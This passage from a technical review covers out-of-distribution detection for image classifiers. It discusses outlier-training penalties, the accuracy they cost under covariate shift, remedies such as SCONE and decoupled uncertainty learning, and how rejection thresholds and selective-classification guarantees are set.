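average over familiar images of L_CE + λ × average over outliers of L_reg.

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It is the negative logarithm of the score that softmax gives to the correct class, so it is 0 if that score is 100% and 0.69 if it is 50%. L_reg penalises confidence on outliers, and λ sets its weight. The outliers don't need labels, because the same penalty applies to all of them.

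In the softmax form, for K classes with scores p₁ to p_K,

L_reg = −(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K).

The penalty is lowest when all K classes get the same score, where it equals log K. If a network with three classes gives an image of a dog scores of 98%, 1% and 1%, the penalty is 3.08. It falls to 1.10 if the scores become even. In operation, the monitor rejects images whose highest score is low.

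The energy form uses the free energy U, which is the energy score with its sign reversed, so familiar images should have low values. The penalty is

average over outliers of max(0, m_out − U)² + average over familiar images of max(0, U − m_in)².

Zhang and colleagues set m_in to −25 and m_out to −7. Training then pushes the scores of familiar images below −25 and those of outliers above −7. Images whose scores are already on the correct side add nothing to the penalty.

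The energy form does not require equal softmax scores, since lowering all logits by the same amount raises U without changing the scores. Zhang and colleagues show that the usual training procedure tends to even out the scores anyway, because it lowers each logit in proportion to its softmax score. The largest logit therefore falls fastest until it is level with the others.

### How uncertainty spreads to known objects

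Training on outliers can affect how the network handles pedestrians in fog, even if the outliers include none, because the network uses the same features for all images. It can reduce the penalty with any feature that separates outliers from familiar images, even one unrelated to the kind of object. Outliers from another source may also differ from familiar images in sharpness, texture or compression. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on outliers tend to overfit such differences between datasets. If a known object in poor conditions shares the feature, the network becomes uncertain about it too.

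Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the softmax penalty, using two collections of outliers, ImageNet-RC (shrunken ImageNet photographs) and TIN-597 (included with OpenOOD v1.5). The table shows the share of altered test images that each network misclassified.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Outliers from ImageNet-RC | Outliers from TIN-597 |
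|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 53.35% | 67.20% | 65.68% |
| Glass blur | 42.35% | 81.99% | 51.96% |
| Frost | 18.02% | 31.78% | 24.64% |
| Fog | 9.61% | 11.43% | 10.56% |
| Brightness | 5.09% | 5.82% | 5.51% |
| Reduced contrast | 18.19% | 16.99% | 16.38% |
| JPEG compression | 18.61% | 21.37% | 41.25% |
| Average of 15 alterations | 23.64% | 32.42% | 30.00% |

Training with ImageNet-RC almost doubled the errors under glass blur but had little effect under JPEG compression, whereas training with TIN-597 more than doubled the errors under compression. Both collections show unknown objects, so the difference probably comes from how their images were made, although this experiment can't confirm that. Accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points under artificial fog, and the networks performed slightly better with reduced contrast. The average loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily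 on which alterations the test includes.

Zhang and colleagues also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a network spreads its scores. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class gets the entire score, to 2.30, when all ten score equally. In a network trained on ImageNet-RC outliers, average entropy rose from 0.04 on clean images to 1.31 under moderate noise and 2.28 under the strongest noise. When scores are this close to even, the correct class can still score highest, but its lead is so small that a slight disturbance can put another class ahead.

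### The sensitive-robust theorem

Zhang and colleagues argue that this conflict is built into the training objective. A detector has to be sensitive to unknown objects, while a classifier has to be robust to changed conditions. Their theorem states that

G ≥ C − √2 × A − 2d,

where the terms have these meanings:

- **G** is the generalisation error, here the average cross-entropy loss on known objects under a covariate shift.
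- **A** is the average of √(L_reg − log K) over the unknown objects in the test. It is 0 when the network gives all of them even scores.
- **d** is the "disparity discrepancy", which measures how differently networks can treat the shifted images and the unknown objects.
- **C** is a constant that depends on the data and on the available class of networks, but not on the particular network.

The quantity d is the largest amount by which the average distance between two networks' scores on the shifted images exceeds their average distance on the unknown objects, over all pairs of networks in the class. The distance for each image is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' scores. It is 0 for identical scores and 1 for scores with no overlap. The value of d is small if two networks that agree about unknown objects must also roughly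 agree about shifted images.

The proof has four steps. T stands for total variation distance.

1. A known inequality (Bretagnolle–Huber) implies that the cross-entropy loss is at least 2T − 1, where T is the distance between the true label and the network's scores.
2. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at least the distance from the true label to even scores, minus the distance from the network's scores to even scores. The loss on shifted images can therefore be small only if the network's scores for them are far from even.
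3. By the definition of d, the network's scores for shifted images are on average at most d further from even than its scores for unknown objects, apart from a constant.
4. Another known inequality (Pinsker's) implies that the distance from even scores is at most √((L_reg − log K)/2) for each unknown object.

These steps show that a lower penalty on unknown objects raises the minimum possible loss on shifted images. The result applies to any network whose softmax scores are nearly even on unknown objects, regardless of the training method.

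This lower bound on the loss implies little about accuracy. If every image has one certain label, and the class of networks includes one that scores all classes equally on every input, then C = 1 − 2/K. For ten classes that is 0.8, so the loss must be at least 0.8 in the most unfavourable case, where A and d are both zero. A network could satisfy this bound by giving the correct class 44% on every image and dividing the rest equally among the other nine. Its loss would be 0.82 and its accuracy 100%. Raising the minimum loss also has no effect on a network whose loss under noise is already above it.

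The bound is often uninformative, because cross-entropy is never negative. With ten classes, it rules out nothing once d reaches 0.4, or once L_reg exceeds its minimum by 0.32 on every unknown object. Zhang and colleagues argue that d should be limited because some unknown objects closely resemble known ones. But d depends on averages, so it can still be large. Suppose a tenth of the unknown objects look just like the shifted images, and flexible networks can tell the rest apart from those images. Two networks could then disagree completely about the shifted images and agree about the other nine tenths of the unknown objects, so d would be at least 0.9. The theorem explains why training may lower accuracy when a network cannot separate the two kinds of shift, but it does not show that a network able to separate them must lose accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add that their analysis does not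 directly cover detectors whose output branch is separate from the class scores.

### Accuracy lost by different methods

The drop of almost 15 percentage points under slight noise came from the softmax penalty with ImageNet-RC outliers. Other leading methods lost less in the following results from Zhang and colleagues. POEM selects the outliers that most resemble familiar images. DPN is a Bayesian method, and one of the remedies below developed from it. "Unknown accepted" is the share of unknown-class images that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

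| Training on CIFAR-10 | Noisy accuracy, ImageNet-RC | Unknown accepted, ImageNet-RC | Noisy accuracy, TIN-597 | Unknown accepted, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with softmax score | 87.35% | 41.96% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Softmax penalty | 72.57% | 6.63% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| Energy penalty | 79.03% | 3.61% | 83.67% | 19.36% |
| POEM | 78.89% | 3.32% | 83.17% | 24.34% |
| DPN | 85.52% | 4.28% | 79.23% | 17.27% |

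With outliers from ImageNet-RC, DPN lost less than two points of accuracy and still detected unknown images almost as well as the best method, but with outliers from TIN-597 it lost eight points. A method's ranking with one collection of outliers is therefore a poor predictor of its performance with another. Losses were also large on CIFAR-100, where POEM lowered accuracy on noisy images from 55.95% to 42.18%. On ImageNet-200, by contrast, the softmax penalty reduced the average error over the 15 alterations from 57.9% to 57.1%.

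Developers can limit the loss of accuracy by giving the penalty less weight. In a separate series of runs on CIFAR-10, an energy penalty with a weight (λ) of 0.0001 reduced the share of unknown images accepted from 20.57% to 14.69%, while the error rate under noise stayed at about 9.5%. At λ = 0.1, the network accepted only 6.11% of unknown images but misclassified 24.38% of noisy images. The softmax penalty was harder to tune. Even a weight of 0.0005 raised the error rate under noise to 13.58%, while cutting the share of unknown images accepted from 35.15% to 8.36%. Making the weight a thousand times larger reduced that share by less than three more percentage points and raised the error rate to 18.53%.

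Li and colleagues found a similar loss in an independent test. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with the softmax penalty and TIN-597 outliers. Outlier training lowered accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shifts. It also significantly reduced accuracy on clean images, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found little change. Detection improved on most sets of unknown images but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

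Li and colleagues also tried giving the network an extra class for unknown objects instead of teaching it to be uncertain. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class was useful only for unknown objects that resembled the examples.

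### SCONE: learning from images recorded in use

In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) take their extra images from the deployed system. These images cost nothing to collect and show the conditions in which the system operates. They are a mixture of familiar images, known objects under changed conditions, and unknown objects, with no labels to tell them apart.

Their method, SCONE, extends an earlier one called WOODS. In WOODS, the monitor rejects an image if its free energy is above 0, and training makes it reject as much of the mixture as possible within two limits. It may reject at most 5% of the labelled training images, and the classification loss on those images must stay below a set level. These limits keep the monitor from rejecting many familiar images, so it should reject mainly unknown objects. But they don't cover known objects under changed conditions,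 so training also makes the monitor reject a pedestrian in fog along with the dog. When half of the mixture consisted of noisy CIFAR-10 images, WOODS lowered accuracy on such images from 75.05% to 52.76%.

SCONE adds a safety margin:

1. Developers start with a trained classifier and draw two batches of images in each round, one from the labelled training set and one from the unlabelled mixture.
2. They train the network to raise the free energy of the mixed images above 0, as in WOODS.
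3. They require at least 95% of the labelled images to have a free energy below a negative margin η, such as −10, instead of merely below 0.
4. They keep the classification loss on the labelled images within its limit.

To reach a free energy of −10, the network has to give a familiar image a large logit for its correct class. Shifted images with similar features tend to get a large logit for their correct class too, which keeps them on the accepted side of the boundary and increases that class's lead over the others.

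Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes with logits g/2 and −g/2. They assume that the features of each shifted image lie within a distance δ of those of a familiar image with the same label, and that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the network classifies every familiar image correctly with a free energy below η, and

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2,

then it also classifies every shifted image correctly. The condition forces g to be more than Lδ away from zero on familiar images. Moving a distance δ changes g by at most Lδ, so its sign, which decides the class, cannot flip.

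The guarantee depends on L staying small as the margin grows. Multiplying all logits by ten lowers the free energy but also makes L ten times larger. The proof also does not cover detecting unknown objects. With logits g/2 and −g/2, free energy never exceeds −log 2, so this simplified monitor would accept every input.

In the main experiment, noisy images made up half of the mixture and house numbers, as the unknown class, a tenth.

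| Margin η | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, clean | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% |
| −50 | 84.56% | 94.83% | 19.24% |

With a margin of −10, the network regained the accuracy lost with WOODS and was almost ten points more accurate than the ordinary network, but the monitor accepted five times as many house numbers as with WOODS. Going beyond −10 made detection worse without improving accuracy further. SCONE therefore gives developers better compromises to choose from, but they still have to trade some detection for accuracy. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet-100, where accuracy under noise rose from 44.46% with WOODS to 65.34% with SCONE, while the share of unknown images accepted rose from 10.50% to 27.13%.

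SCONE was far better at detecting house numbers than the energy score on an ordinary network, wrongly accepting 10.86% of them instead of 35.59%. It was slightly worse on LSUN-C, a set of unknown scenes, accepting 10.23% instead of 8.26%. The gain in accuracy came from the noisy images in the training mixture. SCONE's accuracy was 76.52% without any, barely above the ordinary network's, and 86.18% when they made up 90% of the mixture. The mixture had the same kind of noise as the test, so the gain may be much smaller in conditions the mixture lacks, such as snow for a car that has recorded only fog.

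Methods in the comparison that train only for robustness had the opposite problem. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, raised accuracy under noise from 75.05% to 79.17%, but the energy score then accepted 97.33% of images of house numbers.

### Decoupled uncertainty learning: separating two kinds of uncertainty

In the softmax form of outlier training, the same set of scores has to indicate both which class is most likely and whether the object is known. Zhang and colleagues' method, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), uses a second quantity to indicate whether the object is known. It treats the network's outputs as the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class scores. The final score for class k is its average under this distribution, α_k / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters.

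For example, the parameters 80, 10 and 10 for car, truck and pedestrian give scores of 80%, 10% and 10%, and so do 8, 1 and 1. With the larger parameters, nearly all the probability lies close to those scores, while with the smaller ones many other sets of scores remain plausible, so "distributional uncertainty" is higher. The network gives the same answer in both cases, but a monitor that uses distributional uncertainty can treat them differently.

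DPN, the earlier Bayesian method, also uses a Dirichlet distribution, but it trains the network to give even final scores to outliers. DUL avoids this as follows:

1. Developers start with a trained classifier and record its scores p₀ and distributional uncertainty h₀ for each outlier.
2. They continue training on familiar images with the usual classification loss.
3. For outliers, they penalise the network unless its distributional uncertainty h exceeds h₀ by a margin m.
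4. They also penalise any change in the final scores p for outliers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, which is 0 if p and p₀ are the same.

In its simplest form, the penalty for each outlier is

λ × max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ × KL(p, p₀),

where λ and γ are weights. The scores for outliers do not become more even, so the minimum loss in the theorem does not rise. This removes one cause of lost accuracy but does not guarantee that none is lost.

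The results were nevertheless good. The table compares DUL with an ordinary network, using whichever post-hoc score detected unknown images best.

| Known classes and outliers | Noisy accuracy, ordinary | Noisy accuracy, DUL | Unknown accepted, ordinary | Unknown accepted, DUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | 87.35% | 88.01% | 32.45% | 5.89% |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 87.35% | 87.93% | 32.45% | 6.87% |
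| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 55.95% | 56.27% | 61.51% | 12.49% |
| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 55.95% | 56.19% | 61.51% | 23.32% |
| ImageNet-200, other ImageNet classes | 74.84% | 75.59% | 51.62% | 49.14% |

DUL kept the ordinary network's accuracy in every row. Over the 15 alterations of CIFAR-10, its average error was 23.71% with ImageNet-RC and 24.08% with TIN-597, against 23.64% for the ordinary network. The benefit for detection was large on the small images but only 2.5 points on ImageNet-200, where ordinary outlier training had barely reduced accuracy. The averages also include hard cases. With CIFAR-100 and TIN-597, DUL accepted only 3.80% of one set of unknown scenes but 65.35% of another, Places365.

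Among the older methods, adding step 4 to the energy penalty raised accuracy under noise from 79.03% to 87.45%, while the share of unknown images the monitor accepted rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. Adding it to the softmax penalty raised accuracy from 72.57% to 87.41%, but the share of unknown images accepted rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. The softmax penalty improves detection by making the scores even, which step 4 prevents. The energy penalty conflicts less with step 4 because energy can change while the scores stay the same.

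### Generating both kinds of shift for street scenes

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, study semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They found that networks trained to flag unknown objects on the road also flag known objects with an unusual appearance, such as a car in a different colour or a pedestrian in different clothes. Standard robustness training often does not help, because it changes the weather or colours of the whole image rather than single objects. Their solution is to show the network both kinds of shift in the same picture:

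1. They take the map of class labels for a training scene and paste in the outline of an unknown object.
2. An image generator turns this map into a new picture, with a text prompt that sets the place, time and weather. Known objects now look different, and an unknown object stands among them.
3. Existing segmentation networks check the result, and a filter discards pictures in which the unknown object is missing or looks like a known one.
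4. With the segmentation network frozen, they train a separate uncertainty function on its features. Uncertainty must be higher for unknown objects than for known ones, and roughly equal for a known object in the original and generated pictures.
5. They then train the features as well, ignoring the pixels with the largest classification loss, because the generator may have drawn something there that does not match the label.

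Step 4 trains the monitor not to react to covariate shift. Like DUL, it also separates the signal for unknown objects from the class scores.

The table shows results for two test sets. ACDC-POC contains real scenes at night and in bad weather, with unknown objects added by a generator, and MUAD is fully synthetic. "Segmentation" is mean intersection over union, which is the number of correctly labelled pixels in a class divided by the number of pixels that belong to the class or received its label, averaged over classes. "Known flagged" is the share of pixels of known classes that the monitor flags when it flags 95% of the pixels of unknown objects.

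| Method | Segmentation, ACDC-POC | Known flagged, ACDC-POC | Segmentation, MUAD | Known flagged, MUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.89% | 55.50% | 29.47% | 72.78% |
| RobustNet (robustness only) | 47.41% | 62.65% | 32.18% | 58.64% |
| PEBAL (outlier training) | 45.59% | 14.35% | 29.08% | 47.56% |
| RPL (outlier training) | 46.35% | 1.20% | 29.86% | 24.45% |
| Gao and colleagues | 54.12% | 1.01% | 31.33% | 18.74% |

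Outlier training alone lowered segmentation quality by at most 1.3 points here, a much smaller drop than in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Gao and colleagues' method outperformed the ordinary network in every column, although RobustNet segmented MUAD slightly better than their method did. Their method still involved some trade-off. When they replaced their loss, which compares the uncertainty of known and unknown pixels, with one that sets target values for each, segmentation quality on MUAD rose from 31.33% to 32.68%, but the share of known pixels flagged as unknown also rose, from 18.74% to 24.58%.

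Unlike the CIFAR-10 experiments, this test measures false alarms on known objects under changed conditions. There were almost none on ACDC-POC, but on MUAD, catching 95% of the unknown pixels meant flagging almost a fifth of the known ones. The network had mislabelled some of these flagged known pixels, so not all were false rejections. The generated pictures also limit what the network can learn, as performance was lower for classes that the generator draws badly. Gao and colleagues caution that adding more generated pictures may not help much.

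### Whether the trade-off is gone

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method, DUL, removes the conflict between detecting unknown objects and generalising. Their evidence supports this for the network's accuracy on all images, but not for the answers the monitored system delivers. With ImageNet-RC outliers, DUL's average distributional uncertainty rose from −21.23 on clean images to −16.96 under moderate noise and −14.58 under the strongest noise. The monitor rejects images with high uncertainty, so it will probably reject more images as noise increases, including some that the network classifies correctly.

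SCONE and the segmentation method also train the monitor to accept known objects under changed conditions. But they do so whether or not the network classifies those objects correctly, a weakness they share with full-spectrum detection. SCONE's network still misclassified 15% of the noisy images at its best margin. A monitor that accepted every covariate shift would also accept the images that, according to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, it should reject.

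The methods are also hard to compare because they rely on different extra data. DUL needs a collection of outliers, SCONE needs deployment images that include the relevant shift, and the segmentation method needs a powerful image generator. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SCONE's accuracy under noise was only 78.80%, nine points below DUL's. However, they trained SCONE without any shifted images, and Bai and colleagues had found almost no benefit from the margin in that condition. The comparison is fair if developers have no such images, but it does not show how SCONE would perform with them.

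Research from 2025 gives clearer evidence of the problem than of the remedies working. Li and colleagues confirmed the loss from the standard softmax penalty, and *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested SCONE on data that changes over time. In one experiment, the known images came from four datasets in turn, starting with CIFAR-10. After the first change of dataset, SCONE accepted far more unknown images, and its accuracy fell on both clean and noisy images.

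Naiknaware and colleagues added a penalty for sudden changes in the network's confidence from one period to the next. The penalty generally improved accuracy under noise when the images changed gradually, as in a collection of school portraits spanning a century. For one of the two networks tested on a ten-period photo collection, its effect on detection was mixed. It made no difference when the datasets changed abruptly, because it relies on each period resembling the one before. Naiknaware and colleagues also point to AHA, a method that has outperformed SCONE by asking people to label a selection of the deployment images. These labels give the network direct evidence of which unfamiliar images show known objects, but they require some human work.

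## Setting the rejection threshold, and what balance it can reach

Post-hoc monitors and specially trained networks both give each image a score, but developers must choose the rejection threshold. The score determines which combinations of caught errors and discarded correct answers are possible, and the threshold selects one of them. Even with a good score, a badly chosen threshold can make the network lose most of its generalisation or leave most errors uncaught.

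### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out what the best possible monitor would do if it knew the probability that each answer is right. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the problem in terms of costs. An accepted error costs 1, an accepted correct answer costs nothing, and every rejection costs c. If the network is right on an image with probability p, accepting its answer costs 1 − p on average, while rejecting it costs c. Accepting is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule:

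accept if p ≥ 1 − c, and otherwise reject.

For c = 0.1, the threshold is 90%. Accepting an answer that is 95% likely to be right gives an expected loss of 0.05, half the loss from rejecting it. Accepting one that is 80% likely to be right gives an expected loss of 0.2, so the monitor should reject it, although four out of five such answers are correct. Even the best monitor therefore discards correct answers, because it can use only the probability that an answer is right. To match the model scope exactly, a monitor would have to separate right answers from wrong ones without error, which no real monitor does.

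Chow's rule applies a penalty to every rejection, whereas the earlier counts of harm scored a caught error as 0 and a discarded correct answer as 1. If a missed error scores k, accepting an answer that is correct with probability p does no more expected harm than rejecting it when k(1 − p) ≤ p, or p ≥ k/(k + 1). A threshold of 90% is therefore also right for a system in which a missed error is nine times as bad as a discarded correct answer.

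The cost of a rejection can vary from image to image, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) treats it as a function c(x) of the input. If a car brakes after a rejection, the cost might be 0.01 at walking pace and 0.5 on a motorway, which would give thresholds of 99% and 50%.

Often nobody can quantify these costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of disengaging an autopilot. Developers can instead set a maximum error rate among accepted answers and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The monitor accepts answers whose risk of error is below a cut-off, and if it can accept only some of those exactly at the cut-off, it chooses among them at random. The score therefore has to rank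 the images correctly by risk of error, but it need not be a true probability.

However, a target for the average error rate can lead a monitor to accept high-risk images. Suppose 70% of images have an error risk of 0.5%, 20% have a risk of 5%, and 10% have a risk of 50%. With c = 0.1, Chow's rule accepts only the first two groups, and 1.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that maximises coverage with at most 2% wrong will also accept about 9% of the images with a 50% risk, because the error rate on the other accepted images is below the limit.

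### When the stated confidence is wrong

Developers have to estimate p, for example with the softmax score. Such a score is calibrated if answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. A score calibrated on clear images may not be calibrated on foggy ones. The table shows two ways this can go wrong for 1,000 foggy images when c = 0.1.

| Stated confidence | Answers that are right | Decision under Chow's rule | Cost | Cost of the opposite decision |
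|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | Accept all | 300 | 100 |
| 60% | 950 | Reject all | 100 | 50 |

In the first row, the monitor accepts 300 errors because the network is overconfident. In the second row, the network is underconfident, so the monitor rejects 950 correct answers, nearly all of the network's correct answers on unseen inputs. Outlier training can make a network underconfident, because it often makes the scores for noisy images more even.

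*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct for a network that is overconfident about trucks but not about pedestrians, but they won't help in conditions for which developers have no labelled images.

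Fog tends to worsen the ranking of the images as well as lower their scores, and a new threshold cannot correct the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compares the accuracy of selective classifiers at each coverage with the accuracy a perfect ranking would give, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and cancer images from a different hospital system, among other data. The gap widened as the shifts became stronger.

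Confidence can also stay nearly the same when an input loses information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when it received a third as many video frames. More confident answers were still more reliable at each frame count, but a fixed threshold would have rejected nearly the same share of answers despite the missing evidence.

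### The error rate among accepted answers

Safety requirements often concern the answers that a system acts on. Three quantities determine how many of these are wrong: the network's error rate e, the share m of its errors that the monitor misses, and the share q of its correct answers that the monitor rejects. Accepted errors make up em of all inputs, and accepted correct answers make up (1 − e)(1 − q). Therefore

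error rate among accepted answers = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − q)).

Suppose a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and its developers want at most 2% errors among accepted answers while losing at most 10% of the correct ones. The monitor must then accept at least 720 of the 800 correct answers. If it accepts exactly 720, it can accept at most 14 errors, since 15 out of 735 would be slightly more than 2%. It must therefore reject 186 of the 200 errors, or 93%.

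Rejecting more correct answers does not in itself make this easier. If the monitor rejected half of the correct answers, it would have to catch 96% of the errors, because each missed error would make up a larger share of the accepted answers. A stricter threshold helps only to the extent that it rejects a larger share of the remaining errors than of the remaining correct answers.

The requirement depends far more on the network's own error rate. With the same target of 2% and the same loss of 10%, the formula gives:

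| Network's error rate | Share of errors the monitor has to catch |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 40% | 97% |

When conditions change, the network therefore makes more errors, so the monitor needs to catch a larger share of them, but the monitor's ranking also gets worse.

The AUROC a monitor needs depends on how its scores are distributed. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor would need an AUROC of about 97% to catch 93% of errors while rejecting 10% of correct answers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the softmax score had an AUROC of 86.4% for telling right from wrong answers on familiar photographs. Under the same assumption, a monitor with that AUROC would catch about 61% of errors while rejecting 10% of correct answers, which would lower the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to about 10%.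 To lower it to 2%, the monitor would have to reject more than 60% of correct answers.

### Thresholds for unforeseen conditions

Developers usually set a threshold on labelled images, but they may have none from the conditions that will cause trouble. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They compared four sets of images for choosing a threshold:

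- familiar images only
- familiar images and the threat that the monitor would later face
- familiar images and eight other threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

The nine threats were three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks, the same kinds as in Guérin and colleagues' simulation of a perfect OOD detector. Each served in turn as the target. The test set always contained familiar images and images of the target threat, none of which had been used to set the threshold. Three image collections, two networks for each and four monitoring scores gave 24 monitors, and therefore 216 combinations of monitor and threat.

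They also compared maximising F1 with maximising the g-mean. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the monitor's precision and R is its recall for errors. The g-mean is √(R × S), where S is the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts.

A monitor that rejects everything can still have a high F1. If 80% of the answers in the set are wrong, such a monitor has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. In early runs by Dang and colleagues, maximising F1 led to a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases. They then balanced the set better by repeating images from the smaller group, whether that was the images the network got right or the ones it got wrong. The g-mean does not have this problem, since it is 0 when the monitor rejects everything.

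Maximising balanced F1 generally produced stricter monitors, which caught more errors but preserved fewer correct answers than those set by maximising the g-mean. Thresholds worked best when developers had familiar images and the target threat. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse, and including the target then made no significant difference. When the target was unknown, the best choice was to use familiar images alone and maximise the g-mean. This gave better g-mean scores on the test images than using the other threats and maximising balanced F1, with similar F1 scores.

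Dang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples of threats did not help because a varied collection spreads the scores too widely. Such a collection includes correct answers on images that look very strange and errors on images that look almost normal. They think a narrower group of related threats might work better, but did not test this.

The results are based on rankings, which show that one method is consistently better but not by how much. The paper gives full figures for one case, a Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 network facing an adversarial attack, selected because the choice of threshold set made the largest difference there. The last column is derived from those figures, which imply that the network was wrong on about 25% of the test images.

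| Images used to set the threshold | Measure | Errors caught | Correct answers discarded | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% | 1.8% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% |
| Familiar and target threat | F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% |
| Familiar and target threat | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% | 5.4% |
| Familiar and other threats | F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 3.2% |
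| Familiar and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% | 13.4% |

Every row uses the same score, with an AUROC of 84.8%, but the share of correct answers lost ranges from 16% to 45% depending on the threshold. The only threshold that brought errors below 2% discarded almost half of the correct answers. When the g-mean was used to set the threshold, not knowing the target made little difference if developers used only familiar images, but adding other threats made the monitor miss 39% of the errors.

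Many studies avoid this choice by setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct answers. Dang and colleagues found that maximising the g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean scores than this convention. The convention discards fewer correct answers but catches fewer errors. All these results combine familiar and altered images, so they do not show how many of the discarded correct answers came from altered images.

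### Tuning a monitor to a stated objective

F1 and the g-mean each weigh safety against availability in a fixed way. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets developers choose their own balance. The tool includes 19 monitors. A developer supplies a network and its familiar data, and can ask, for example, for a monitor that detects the most blurred images while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones.

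Monitizer then tries different settings for the monitor's threshold and other parameters. It can pick them at random, work through a grid, or adjust them step by step towards a better result. It checks each candidate on validation images of the chosen kind, then evaluates the best one on separate test images of many kinds. If the developer names several kinds of image to detect, Monitizer repeats the search with different weights on each kind, to show how much improving detection of one reduces detection of another.

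One example used a random search with a network that classified MNIST digits. The objective was to reject CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of digits. ODIN is a variant of the softmax score.

| Monitor | Familiar digits rejected | Photographs rejected | Blurred digits rejected | Noisy digits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3.3% | 17% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Box | 9.1% | 0% | 9.7% | 9.3% |
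| ODIN | 16.9% | 2% | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| Gaussian | 28.9% | 99% | 20.1% | 28.6% |

The Gaussian monitor detected nearly all the photographs, but it also rejected almost as many familiar digits as the objective allowed. The other three monitors stayed well below that limit, so a more thorough search might have found better settings for them. When Azeem and colleagues changed the objective to detecting Japanese characters and used a grid search for the energy score, it outperformed the Gaussian monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits. A monitor's ranking on one kind of image therefore depends partly on what its developers tuned it to detect.

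The 70% limit applies only to familiar images. Monitizer's standard evaluation treats every blurred digit as one the monitor should reject, even if the network classifies it correctly, so tuning a monitor to detect blur works against generalisation. Developers can program their own objectives, so they could instead limit the share of correct answers the monitor rejects in each condition.

### Guarantees when conditions stay the same

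Testing a threshold shows how it performed on one set of images. Selective classification theory can turn such a test into a guarantee, but only under certain assumptions.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study when a classifier that may abstain can be guaranteed never to make an error. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes and that the true rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers only when these candidates agree. Since the true rule is among them, a unanimous answer must be right.

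Suppose a number is "large" if it is above some unknown cut-off, and the training examples show that 3 is small and 7 is large. Every cut-off between 3 and 7 fits these examples. The classifier can safely answer for numbers up to 3 and from 7 upwards, but must abstain in between. More examples would narrow the gap.

With a finite number of candidate classifiers, the guaranteed limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. There may be no useful guarantee when the number of candidates is infinite. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any strategy that never errs must reject every input. Other distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians, still allow a guarantee on the share of inputs accepted.

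Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that a perfect rule exists. Their strategy is meant to match the best candidate rule on the inputs it accepts, and under a condition on the learning problem, it rejects a smaller share of inputs as training data grows. Running it exactly takes too much computation, so they approximate it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set a more modest goal that suits ordinary neural networks. They take a finished network and any confidence score, and look for a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

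1. They run the network on m labelled calibration images and sort these by confidence.
2. They try a threshold in the middle of the list and count the accepted images and the errors among them.
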